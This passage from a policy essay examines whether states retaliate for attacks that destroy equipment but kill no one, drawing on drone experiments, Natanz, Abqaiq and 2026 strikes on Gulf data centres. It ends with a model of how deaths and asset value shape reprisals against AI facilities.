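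Lin-Greenberg found a wider gap among his 78 officers. They read that a rival's attack aircraft was approaching a base in the Middle East, closer than on five earlier flights, and was not answering the radio. Of those who read that it was an Iranian-designed Shahed 129 drone, 51 percent would shoot it down. Of those who read that it was a crewed Su-25 jet, 10 percent would shoot it down and 82 percent would send fighters to intercept it. In a separate sample of 303 members of the public, 36 percent would shoot down the drone and 9 percent would shoot down the jet.

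The seven wargame teams faced a similar problem, with a Katunian attack aircraft half an hour from an air base that American forces were using. The three teams that faced a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as that the pilot was defecting, was lost or had a broken radio. All three sent up fighters to escort the jet away, and none planned to shoot it down unless the situation got worse. The four teams that faced a drone were quicker to assume hostile intent, even though it had behaved in the same way, and one called its plan a "turkey shoot".

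Moral hazard is probably only one cause of this difference. Players said that shooting down a drone took no life, which could mean that they expected a mild response or that they didn't want to kill anyone. Lin-Greenberg thinks they assumed their rivals would react as they would, but no player said so outright. One fighter pilot gave a purely practical reason. Warning shots have little effect on a drone because nobody is aboard to see them, so his team went straight from intercepting it to shooting it down.

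The respondents were also defending territory against an intruder. Someone who would shoot down a drone on its way to a base might not attack one flying over international waters, or any other machine that posed no threat. These experiments are therefore at most weak evidence about unprovoked attacks on equipment.

The CNAS figures allow a rough answer to Alnajar's objection that Lin-Greenberg never weighed the greater number of drone incidents against their lower risk of escalation. If we treat the approval rates as probabilities, which they are not, the rival would shoot down 72 of 100 drones sent into disputed territory, and the owner would escalate after 23 percent of those losses, or about 17 times. The rival would shoot down 45 of 100 crewed aircraft, and the owner would escalate after 64 percent of those losses, or about 29 times.

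On these numbers, a drone flight is less likely to lead to escalation than a crewed one, even though people shoot drones down more often. But a state that replaced each crewed flight with two drone flights would see about 33 escalations instead of 29. The break-even point is about 1.7 drone flights for each crewed one. States could easily exceed that ratio, since removing the pilot makes them more willing to fly. In the same survey, almost 52 percent of Americans would send drones into an area where half might be shot down, and noticeably fewer would send crewed aircraft.

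### A death in a collision and a death in a storm

Political scientists have also tested the effect of deaths in experiments that don't mention drones. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) had 1,761 Americans read about a tense dispute between the United States and China over the East China Sea. A control group read nothing more. Others read about an additional incident and then answered questions about how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

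In one version, China deliberately shot down an American military plane and the pilot died. Support for using military force, if necessary, was 64 percent, compared with 40 percent in the control group. People also became more willing to accept economic losses, further military deaths and some risk of war. However, the shootdown may have persuaded them that China was more aggressive than they had thought, which might have made them want a firmer policy even if the pilot had lived.

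Dafoe and his co-authors dealt with this problem by making the death depend on luck. Two further groups read that a Chinese plane had made several dangerously close passes at an American one. In one version the planes nearly collided, and in the other they collided on the third pass and the American pilot died. Both groups judged China's intentions about the same, but 58 percent supported force after the collision, compared with 46 percent after the near miss.

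This comes closer than the shootdown to isolating the effect of a death, but the collision also destroyed a plane. A version in which the pilot ejected safely would have shown how much of the 12-point rise was due to the lost plane. Respondents in Lin-Greenberg's surveys did want a stronger response to the loss of an aircraft when the pilot died than when the pilot was rescued.

A fifth group read that an American pilot had died in a crash during a storm on a routine exercise. Support for force did not rise detectably, so a death during a dispute is not enough by itself to increase it. People reacted when the other side had caused the death, or had at least taken the risk that led to it.

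Dafoe and colleagues asked people what had influenced their answers. The deadly incidents led people to give more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. The effect on concern for America's reputation was weaker, which agrees with Musgrave and Ward's tripwire experiments. But the most important consideration overall was avoiding a conflict that could cost lives.

The experiment's questions were about asserting a claim in a continuing dispute, not about choosing a reprisal. A person could support force to defend American access to the East China Sea but still oppose bombing a Chinese airfield over one death. The experiment shows that deaths make the public firmer in such a dispute, but not how many deaths would lead it to demand a strike.

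### Attacks on infrastructure

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing responses to an attack on a power station or data centre. In it, 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched television news reports depicting cyber or conventional terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only lethal ones produced strong support for military retaliation. Anger mediated the link between seeing an attack and wanting a response.

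People thus treated deaths as a threshold even when the target was something the public depends on. The finding extends the drone results beyond aircraft and soldiers, and it supports the emotional side of Lin-Greenberg's theory more than his own wargames did. It also comes from three countries rather than one.

Applying findings about cyberattacks directly to missiles would be a mistake. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of covert attacks, cites work by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider in which the public was less willing to retaliate for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects. If that holds generally, a missile that wrecked an empty power station would probably provoke more support for retaliation than a computer virus that shut it down for as long. People may also react differently to an attack by a government than to one by terrorists, because a government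 can hit back much harder.

### Respondents outside the United States

Most of this evidence comes from Americans imagining an attack on the world's strongest military. Many of the civilians were volunteers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose users tend to be younger and more liberal than the general population. This skew affects the overall percentages more than the gaps between groups, because participants were randomly assigned to read different versions. A more hawkish sample might still show a smaller gap, since CNAS found that hawkish respondents were less reluctant than others to escalate over a drone.

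CNAS's survey of 263 people in India is the clearest warning against generalising from the American results. The Indian respondents were substantially more willing than the Americans to escalate after losing a drone. They were slightly more willing still after losing a crewed aircraft, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in their willingness to shoot down a rival's drone or crewed plane. With about 130 people reading each version, CNAS could easily have missed a real gap of ten points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the American gap of 41 points. The effect is therefore almost certainly smaller in the Indian sample.

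Other foreign evidence is closer to the American pattern. The 102 non-American experts in the CNAS survey answered much as the American experts did, though both groups had volunteered in the same way and may have belonged to the same professional circles. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times that he had not run his study with foreign officers, but that in a single conversation a retired senior Chinese officer had talked about drones and crewed aircraft very much as American officers do.

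Dafoe and his co-authors got similar results when they piloted their experiment in China. In a later study there, *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that leaders who draw attention to foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A government that wants to ignore a lost drone therefore has a good reason to say little about it, even where it controls the press.

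CNAS suggests that Indians answered differently because of the long conflict with Pakistan over Kashmir. People used to border clashes may be readier to respond to small attacks. If this is right, the gap between responses to attacks on drones and on crewed aircraft depends on how peaceful relations were beforehand. The American surveys took place when the United States and Iran were not exchanging fire. Americans surveyed in May 2026, after three months of war, might have answered more like the Indians.

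## Attacks on fixed facilities: Natanz, Abqaiq and the data centres struck in 2026

An AI facility has more in common with a refinery than with a drone, because it stands on a state's territory, costs billions of dollars and cannot move. People work inside it, but an attacker who strikes at night, or hits only the cooling plant outside, may kill none of them. Attacks on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and Saudi Arabia's oil plant at Abqaiq show how governments responded to heavy losses of equipment before 2026. In that year's war, data centres on both sides were attacked.

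### Sabotage at Natanz

Natanz houses centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactors or, at much higher levels, for bombs. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it wrecked about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. It is not known to have killed anyone. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility.

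Iran did not respond with open force. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The attackers also kept quiet, so he could play down the loss, as Washington did with its lost drones in the Cold War. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers linked to the Revolutionary Guard overwhelmed the websites of American banks with traffic. A leaked US National Security Agency memo described this as retaliation for Western activity against Iran's nuclear programme. If so, Iran replied in what Schelling called the same currency, attacking computers in response to an attack on its own.

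In the same period someone, probably Israel, killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists. The last of them, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, worked at Natanz and died in January 2012 when a magnetic bomb exploded on his car. A month later a similar bomb wounded an Israeli diplomat's wife in Delhi, and police in Georgia found another on an Israeli embassy car. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. If Israel was right, Iran responded to damaged machines with hacking but used bombs after its scientists were killed, which is consistent with a casualty threshold. But nobody openly admitted any of these attacks, so the comparison depends on guesses about who did what and why.

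Events in 2020 and 2021 fit the pattern less well, because Iran responded in much the same way to the killing of a scientist and to the loss of machines. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran reported no deaths, called the explosion sabotage and said it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. That November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, and Iran's parliament passed a law requiring uranium enrichment to 20 percent. On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges, again with no reported deaths. Iran blamed Israel, promised revenge and announced two days later that it would enrich to 60 percent, closer to the level of about 90 percent typically used in weapons.

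Higher enrichment is hard to place on the earlier scale of responses because it involves no force but probably worried Israel more than a missile fired at an empty building would have. It also undid some of the saboteurs' gains, since they presumably wanted to slow the programme. Iran had another reason to enrich further. Talks on restoring the 2015 nuclear deal were under way in Vienna, and a larger stock of enriched uranium gave it something to trade. An Israeli-owned ship also came under attack off the United Arab Emirates on the day of the announcement, but Iran and Israel had been attacking each other's shipping for weeks, so the attack may have had nothing to do with Natanz.

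In June 2025 the United States bombed Natanz and two other nuclear sites, and Iran retaliated openly by firing missiles at Al Udeid. The American bombs seem to have killed no one at the sites, although Israel had killed hundreds of Iranians elsewhere in the preceding days. Trump announced the bombing within hours, so Iran's leaders could not play it down. They may have held back after the earlier sabotage as much because of its secrecy as because no one had died.

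### Half of Saudi Arabia's oil

Before dawn on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Abqaiq, the world's largest oil-processing plant, and the Khurais oil field. No one is known to have died. The attack stopped production of 5.7 million barrels a day, about half of Saudi output and 5 percent of the world's supply. At roughly 60 dollars a barrel, that oil was worth about 340 million dollars a day, so in less than ten hours the lost output was worth more than the Global Hawk that Iran had shot down in June. The final cost was lower than this rate implies, because the oil stayed in the ground, Saudi Arabia supplied customers from storage and repairs took only weeks.

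The Houthis claimed the attack on Abqaiq. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. Pompeo called it an act of war, and Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded". He then imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia. American officials later told Reuters that the United States had also carried out a secret cyber operation against Iran. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia launched a military strike on Iran in response.

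Apart from sending troops, the United States responded almost exactly as it had to the loss of one drone three months earlier. The amount of damage evidently did not determine how much force Trump was willing to use. Ownership may have mattered more, since Trump said the attack was on Saudi Arabia and not on the United States. The Saudis also had many other plants that Iran could hit if the fighting went on, and there was some doubt about where the missiles had come from.

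Trump ordered airstrikes in December 2019, after the death of one American contractor near Kirkuk. The militia he bombed was a much easier opponent than Iran, so the contrast with Abqaiq exaggerates the effect of the contractor's death. Still, he used force after a small rocket attack but not after the attack on Abqaiq, which cut Saudi Arabia's oil output by half.

### Three Amazon data centres on 1 March

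The American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. The table lists the strikes on computing sites reported since then, including one that local authorities denied.

| Date | Site | Damage | Deaths at the site | Who claimed it or took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
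| 1 March | Two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Structural damage, fire, water and loss of power | Amazon did not say | Iranian media called the Bahrain strike deliberate |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah building, Tehran | Reportedly destroyed | Several, according to Iranian media | Iran blamed the United States and Israel |
| Late March | Amazon's cloud services in Bahrain | Disruption after drone activity | Not known | Not known |
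| 1 April | Company site in Bahrain, reportedly Amazon's | Fire, extent unclear | No figure released | Revolutionary Guard |
| 2 April | Oracle data centre, Dubai | None, according to Dubai | None known | Revolutionary Guard, though Dubai denied any strike |
| 6 April | AI centre at Sharif University, Tehran | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| 21 July | Amazon site in Bahrain | Destroyed, according to the Guard | Not known | Revolutionary Guard |

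*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, dates all three hits on Amazon data centres to the morning of 1 March. Iranian Shahed drones struck two buildings in the UAE directly, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. W.Media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026) dates one of the UAE hits and the Bahrain hit to 2 March, which may be when Amazon disclosed them. Amazon first attributed the resulting outage to connectivity and power problems, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

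Amazon groups its data centres into "availability zones", each with separate power and cooling, so that others can take over when one fails. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE. Fire crews cut the power, and the systems that put out the fires caused water damage. About 60 Amazon services failed, and banking, payment and delivery apps stopped working across the region.

The first reports made the damage seem modest. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article from 3 March, reported that the disruption appeared localised and limited, and that Amazon said its recovery work in the UAE was making progress. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that by September the company was unable to restore the data held at some of its sites in the two countries. Amazon said the damage was more than its services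 were designed to withstand. Later strikes may account for some of this, but a government choosing a reprisal in early March would have had only a rough idea of how much damage the attack had done. Leaders can often learn how many people have died much sooner than how much data is permanently lost, which is one practical reason to base a response on deaths.

Casualties from the strikes of 1 March cannot be ruled out. Amazon did not say whether any employees were injured, according to The Record. If an American engineer had died, family or colleagues would probably have said so publicly by now. The death of a local guard or cleaner might have received much less attention in a week when missiles were also hitting airports and hotels.

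Iran probably meant to hit the data centres in the UAE. RUSI considers this highly likely because Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly accurately and a data centre is large. Its intent in Bahrain is less clear. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to the Iranian news agency Fars, Iran targeted the site deliberately to find out whether it supported enemy forces. But Amazon said that the drone had come down nearby, so either it missed or Fars presented an accident as a deliberate strike.

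Whatever the intention, attacking a data centre was also attractive to Iran because it hurt the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest and affected companies that drive the American stock market. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings were used for military work. Such use matters mainly for whether they were lawful targets.

### Bank Sepah

Early on 11 March a missile hit a building on Haghani Street in Tehran that belonged to Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays Iran's soldiers. Reports disagree about what was inside. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in London, reported in *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) that the missile destroyed the bank's digital security centre while it was processing military salaries. The Jerusalem Post called the building a data centre. ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked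 to US, Israel* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes an "administrative building", and IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) describes a branch. One building could have held servers, offices and a public counter, so all four accounts may be partly right. Both outlets that mention a computing centre relied on unnamed sources.

The reports on deaths also differ. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that the attackers had bombed the bank "while full of employees", but did not say anyone had died. Iranian media reported an unspecified number of staff deaths, according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* (2026). Global Village Space's *Iran Vows to Strike US–Israel Economic Targets After Bank Attack in Tehran* adds that several employees died while working an extra shift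 to prepare salaries. The first reports from Iran International and IranWire mention no deaths.

HRANA (2026), a group that monitors human rights in Iran, counted at least 14 civilians killed across the country that day, but its examples of places hit do not include the bank. An extra shift would explain why people were in an office before dawn, so some staff probably died, though the number is unknown.

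Some coverage presents the strike as a reply in kind to Iran's attacks on Amazon. Goldman writes in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, a CNN article published in August, that Iran had bombarded its neighbours' data centres and that the United States "responded by attacking one of Iran's", evidently Bank Sepah's.

The evidence that the missile strike on the bank was revenge for the attacks on Amazon's data centres is thin. Iran blamed the United States and Israel together, while the headline of Shafaq News' *Tehran vows revenge for Israeli strike on national bank* (2026) attributes the strike to Israel alone. If Israel fired the missile, the strike was not an American reply. Stopping soldiers' pay was also a sufficient military reason to hit the bank. The bank's online services had failed the day before in what The Jerusalem Post called an apparent cyberattack, although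 Iranian outlets denied any hacking. If the bank was hacked, the two attacks would look more like a campaign against the army's payroll than revenge for Amazon.

Iran first responded to the strike with a threat. A military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaqari, said the attack was forcing Iran to target economic centres and banks linked to the United States and Israel, and told people throughout the region to stay a kilometre away from banks. Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guard, published a list of possible targets that included offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

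Iran's threat led Citigroup and Standard Chartered to begin evacuating their Dubai offices, and HSBC to close its branches in Qatar, before Iran had carried any of it out, according to W.Media.

### From the evacuation warning to the ceasefire

Amazon reported another disruption in Bahrain in late March after drone activity. At the end of the month, the Guard declared that companies in the region linked to 18 American technology firms were legitimate targets. *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Cisco, HP, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft among the firms. The Guard accused the firms of supporting the war against Iran and told their employees to leave their workplaces.

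The warning may have been an attempt to limit deaths. Staff in a building can act as a tripwire for retaliation, even if their employer never intended it, and an attacker can remove that tripwire by persuading them to leave. But the Guard may have cared more about closing the offices, which a frightening announcement could do without a missile. An attacker can also issue a warning to blame the victims for staying.

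On 1 April, the day after the announcement, Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were fighting a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. It did not name the company or report any casualties. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon's cloud operations had been damaged (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

On 2 April the Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud computing centre in Bahrain, presumably in the same attack. It called this its first action against "espionage" firms, although Iranian drones had hit Amazon on 1 March. The Guard may have been counting only from its warning, or the operators of those drones may not have been following any policy against technology companies.

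In the same round of announcements, the Guard said it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the emirate's media office called this false. Both sides had a motive to mislead, the Guard to look powerful and Dubai to look safe. Without evidence of damage, the reported Oracle attack should not be counted as a strike.

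On 6 April an attack reportedly hit the AI centre at Sharif University in Tehran. Of the Iranian sites attacked, it would be the one that most resembles an AI facility. However, there is no firm account of who was inside or of Iranian retaliation for the loss, so the case adds little to the comparison with drones. Goldman does not seem to have included it, since he mentions only one site in Iran among the at least five data centres he counts as attacked by the two countries.

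In the first days of April the Guard had also threatened Stargate UAE, a computing complex in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other companies. It will cost 30 billion dollars and draw one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The site is near Al Dhafra air base, which houses American troops, so a missile aimed at the complex could go astray and kill Americans. An attack on the base could also damage the complex by accident.

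### The July strike on Bahrain

The ceasefire of 7 April was followed by a memorandum on ending the war, signed on the night of 18 June. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) that the United States resumed its attacks on 8 July and that Trump declared the ceasefire over on 9 July.

On 21 July Iranian media reported that the Guard had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that neither Amazon nor the American and Bahraini governments confirmed it. Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not specify what they might have damaged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*.

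Goldman treats the July strike as real and mentions satellite images showing extensive damage to the site. However, missiles or drones had already hit the site in the spring, so the images do not prove that there was a strike in July. He also dates the first attack to 30 April, during the ceasefire. This is probably a mistake, because 30 April is when Amazon last updated its public notice about the outage, according to TechSpot.

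Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months. If the missiles did hit, they destroyed little that customers were still using and probably killed few people, unless repair crews were there. The Guard made a dramatic announcement, but Amazon lost little more than it already had. A government asked to retaliate would have had almost no new harm to respond to.

### New threats and a different design for Stargate

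The clearest response by any government to the attacks on data centres has been defensive. The UAE is revising its plans for the five-gigawatt AI campus of which Stargate is the first phase, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September. It will probably build several sites across the country, some of them underground, instead of one covering ten square miles. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, as Iran decided to do with its centrifuge assembly after the 2020 explosion. The Straits Times reports that the new design includes interceptors against drones and missiles. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

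These measures limit how much the UAE could lose in one attack without requiring it to fight Iran. Because they make sense whether or not an attack would kill anyone, they are little evidence of any Emirati casualty threshold.

Iran repeated its threats in the autumn. In October, Iranian state television warned that further American attacks would put data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables at risk (Press TV, *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia*, 2026). On 30 November, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran would attack American-linked data centres in the region if the United States resumed its strikes. He said the result would be the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026).

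Rezaei presented AI sites as a new kind of target, saying, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers." *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026), which quotes him, describes the sites Iran had already hit as non-AI data centres. That distinction is not sharp, because the American military reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud during the war, though nobody has shown that the damaged buildings were involved.

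His economic forecast is hard to believe. *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that the United States will have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030. The Gulf states have also shown that they can shoot down many missiles. The threat could still work on governments closer to Iran. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thought it was also meant to make Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha urge Washington not to attack, according to *伊朗警告* (文, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. To achieve that, Iran only needs to make investors and insurers nervous.

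### Why the responses are hard to isolate

A state has retaliated for an attack if it would have done less had the attack not happened. In peacetime this is often easy to judge, because the state would otherwise have done nothing. By March 2026, however, the United States and Israel were exchanging attacks with Iran every day. HRANA recorded at least 208 attacks on Iran in the 24 hours that included the strike on Bank Sepah. If the United States had added five targets in retaliation for the strikes on Amazon's data centres, the daily total would have risen by less than 3 percent, and it could easily have varied by more than that from day to day for other reasons.

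It is also hard to tell which Iranian attacks were responses to a particular strike. On the day of the bank strike, the Guard announced its most extensive attacks yet on Israel, according to an IranWire headline. The timing alone does not show that these were revenge, because an operation of that size takes time to prepare and Iran had been attacking Israel since the war began.

In the notation used earlier, P(F | D = 0) and P(F | D ≥ 1) are both close to 1 in a war like this, because a government that bombs its enemy every night will bomb it after any attack, lethal or not. By the time the Guard claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site in July, the United States had struck Iran on ten consecutive nights. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, report that Central Command said those strikes were meant to weaken Iran's ability to attack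 commercial ships. Neither an eleventh night of bombing nor a pause would therefore have shown whether Washington cared about Amazon's servers.

Retaliation during a war can still be identified in other ways. A government may say which attack it is responding to, as Central Command did after Iran shot down a drone in May. It may also choose an unusual target or break a lull in the fighting. A strike on a data centre during the ceasefire would have been the most informative case, because an American attack the next day would have stood out, but none of the strikes in the table took place between 7 April and 8 July.

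It is also unclear whose deaths should count. The buildings belonged to an American company, stood on Emirati or Bahraini soil and probably had staff from many countries. If a drone had killed an Indian technician at a data centre in Dubai, it would have been an "own death" for the UAE because it happened on Emirati territory, and for India because the victim was Indian. It would have been one for the United States only if Washington chose to treat Amazon's workforce as its own. The research on drones does not resolve this, because an aircraft and its crew usually belong to the same state.

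The lack of a visible American reprisal for the Amazon strikes is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Washington may have held back because no American was known to have died. Or it may have thought that it was already hitting Iran as hard as it wanted, or that Amazon's losses were a matter for the host governments, as Trump had said of Abqaiq.

### Deaths and property in Iran's stated reasons

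Iran explained its own attacks and threats more often than the United States did, and its explanations changed from one occasion to the next.

| Iranian action | Reason given | Deaths or property? |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Amazon, 1 March | To find out whether the centres helped enemy forces | Neither |
| Threat against banks and economic targets, 11 March | The bombing of a bank with its staff inside | Both |
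| Strike on Amazon in Bahrain, early April | "Assassinations" of Iranians | Deaths |
| Claimed strike on Amazon in Bahrain, 21 July | An American attack on an unfinished nuclear plant, strikes on civilian areas, and Amazon's work for US intelligence | Mostly property |
| Threats in October and November | Any renewed American attack | Neither |

After the Bank Sepah strike, Iranian officials stressed different things. Zolfaqari, a spokesman, called the attack "illegitimate and uncommon" because it had hit a bank, and threatened to strike banks in return. Foreign minister Araghchi wrote that Iran's national infrastructure was under attack, then described the bank's employees working to make sure that Iranians had food for the New Year. Zolfaqari was justifying attacks on banks and needed to establish that the other side had attacked one first, while Araghchi was seeking sympathy abroad, which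 made the workers more useful to mention.

In April the Guard said it was answering killings, but part of its response was an attack on a data centre. A strict policy of answering in kind would have meant killing someone. The choice of a data centre was not restraint, because in the same statement the Guard listed attacks on seven air bases and a hideout of American troops and boasted of casualties among them. The data centre was one of many targets, most of them chosen for other reasons.

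The explanation given in July is the most useful for judging whether Iran needs deaths to justify a reprisal. Sputnik and TechSpot report that the Guard was responding to an American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which was still under construction. The Guard could have cited deaths instead. *Иран нанес удар по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне* (Карташов, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, reports Iran's health ministry as saying that American bombing had killed at least 50 people and injured 517 in the previous week. The article also gives a broader version of the Guard's reason, which adds attacks on civilian areas to those on construction sites. But at least in the version that most outlets repeated, the Guard treated damage to an unfinished plant as sufficient reason for a reprisal.

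There are reasons to interpret this cautiously. Attacking one expensive building in return for another sounds proportionate, and the Guard may have cited Darkhovin because it was the closest match. According to Goldman, Iran also said it had hit Amazon again because the company provided cloud services to American military intelligence, a reason that would have applied even if the United States had never struck Darkhovin. The Guard had also been threatening American technology companies since March, long before that strike.

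In 2026, Iran never had to decide how to respond to an attack that destroyed only equipment. HRANA had recorded more than 1,800 deaths in Iran by 11 March, and American bombs were killing people again in July. Iran's leaders would have had reason to strike whether they cared only about lives or only about buildings. The explosions at Natanz in 2020 and 2021 are better evidence of how Iran responds to material damage alone, because they came in peacetime and Iran reported no deaths. Iran promised revenge then too, but its most visible response was to enrich more uranium.

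## What this implies for strikes on AI facilities

Few people work in a data centre, so a missile that wrecked one might kill hardly anyone. States tend to show restraint when an attack kills none of their own people. This seems to imply that a state would also show restraint after losing an AI facility, and that a rival could destroy one without starting a war.

The earlier cases suggest only that the second step tends to hold, and most involve aircraft or soldiers. The first step is also less certain than it looks.

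### How many people a strike would kill

A finished data centre needs few people for its size. Its technicians, guards, cleaners and contractors typically number very roughly between a few dozen and a few hundred. They work in shifts, so a large building may hold only a handful of people at three in the morning. Companies rarely publish how many people are inside at a given hour, and an attacker could easily guess wrong, as North Korea probably did about the EC-121, which carried 31 people.

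A site under construction is very different, because a large campus can have several thousand workers on it at once. Developers often open the first halls while crews are still building the next ones. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in June 2026, describe an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a proposed campus in Utah that would cover 40,000 acres. Projects of that size could have builders on site for years.

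As a project advances, the death toll from a strike would therefore fall while the value of the loss would rise. A half-built campus may hold thousands of people and few working chips, but by the time it is finished, most of the people have left and the chips are running. The argument for restraint is strongest for a finished facility, even though that is the one its owner would least want to lose.

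A strike might also kill people far from the site. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that AI systems now handle complex tasks in emergency response, transport and healthcare. An outage that delayed ambulances could kill people even if nobody at the data centre was hurt. Such deaths would probably provoke less anger than the death of a pilot, because they would emerge slowly and nobody could be sure that the outage had caused them. A government could still cite them or leave them out, depending on whether it wanted to retaliate.

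All this concerns a single strike, but Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, thinks stopping a great power's AI development would take far more. His paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* refers to hundreds of AI-related targets, which he believes neither the United States nor China could hit in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Even if 300 conventional strikes killed an average of only five people each, 1,500 people would die, far more than any state absorbed in the earlier cases.

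### Why an AI facility is harder to lose than a drone

Armed forces buy drones partly because they can accept losing them. The losses usually happen abroad or over the sea, and the armed forces can refuse to comment. A government could not deny a fire at a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, and the company's customers would notice the outage within minutes.

Most data centres are replaceable too. The United States had more than 3,905 of them in July 2025, according to the Benson-Bertsch Center for International Trade and Security (2025) at the University of Georgia, and cloud companies can often move work from one to another. But the Modern War Institute article warns that much of a country's economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen very large campuses. Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that data centres are "a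 critical building block of AI capabilities at the national level". Losing one of the largest could slow a country's AI development until the chips, transformers and buildings were replaced.

A loss this large changes the result of the earlier inequality, in which a state retaliates if 2D + V + R exceeds C. D is its deaths, V its material loss, R the damage to its reputation, and C the losses it risks by retaliating. Suppose a leading AI facility is worth 12, four times as much as the drone, and R stays at 2. The table also includes a reprisal against a nuclear-armed rival, where the risk of a wider war raises C to 50. As before, the numbers are invented.

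| What the state lost | 2D + V + R | Strike expected to kill 150 (C = 12) | Strike on a nuclear-armed rival (C = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone or an ordinary data centre, no deaths | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | Not justified | Not justified |
| A leading AI facility, no deaths | 0 + 12 + 2 = 14 | Justified | Not justified |
| A leading AI facility, ten deaths | 20 + 12 + 2 = 34 | Justified | Not justified |

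Losing the AI facility justifies a retaliatory strike even when nobody dies, because the facility is so valuable, whereas losing a drone did not. Against the nuclear-armed rival, the state's threshold is 19 deaths, so it holds back even after ten. A state that did nothing after losing an AI facility to a nuclear power might therefore be afraid of the war that could follow, and the small number of deaths might have little to do with it. An attacker that mistook this fear for indifference to the loss of machines could badly misjudge the response to a second strike.

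Real governments have not always behaved as if V worked this way, since neither the damage at Abqaiq nor the sabotage at Natanz led to an open strike. But Saudi Arabia repaired Abqaiq within weeks, and Iran was much weaker than the countries it blamed for Natanz, so neither case is a good guide to what the United States or China would do if the other openly bombed its best AI facility.

The location of a data centre also matters. Vogt and Kollars expect that data centres inside the United States or China will be fairly safe from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks", because hitting one means attacking the homeland of a great power. In Schelling's terms, a border is a line that both sides can see, and a missile crosses it even if nobody dies. Crossing it could easily matter more to a president than the number of technicians killed.

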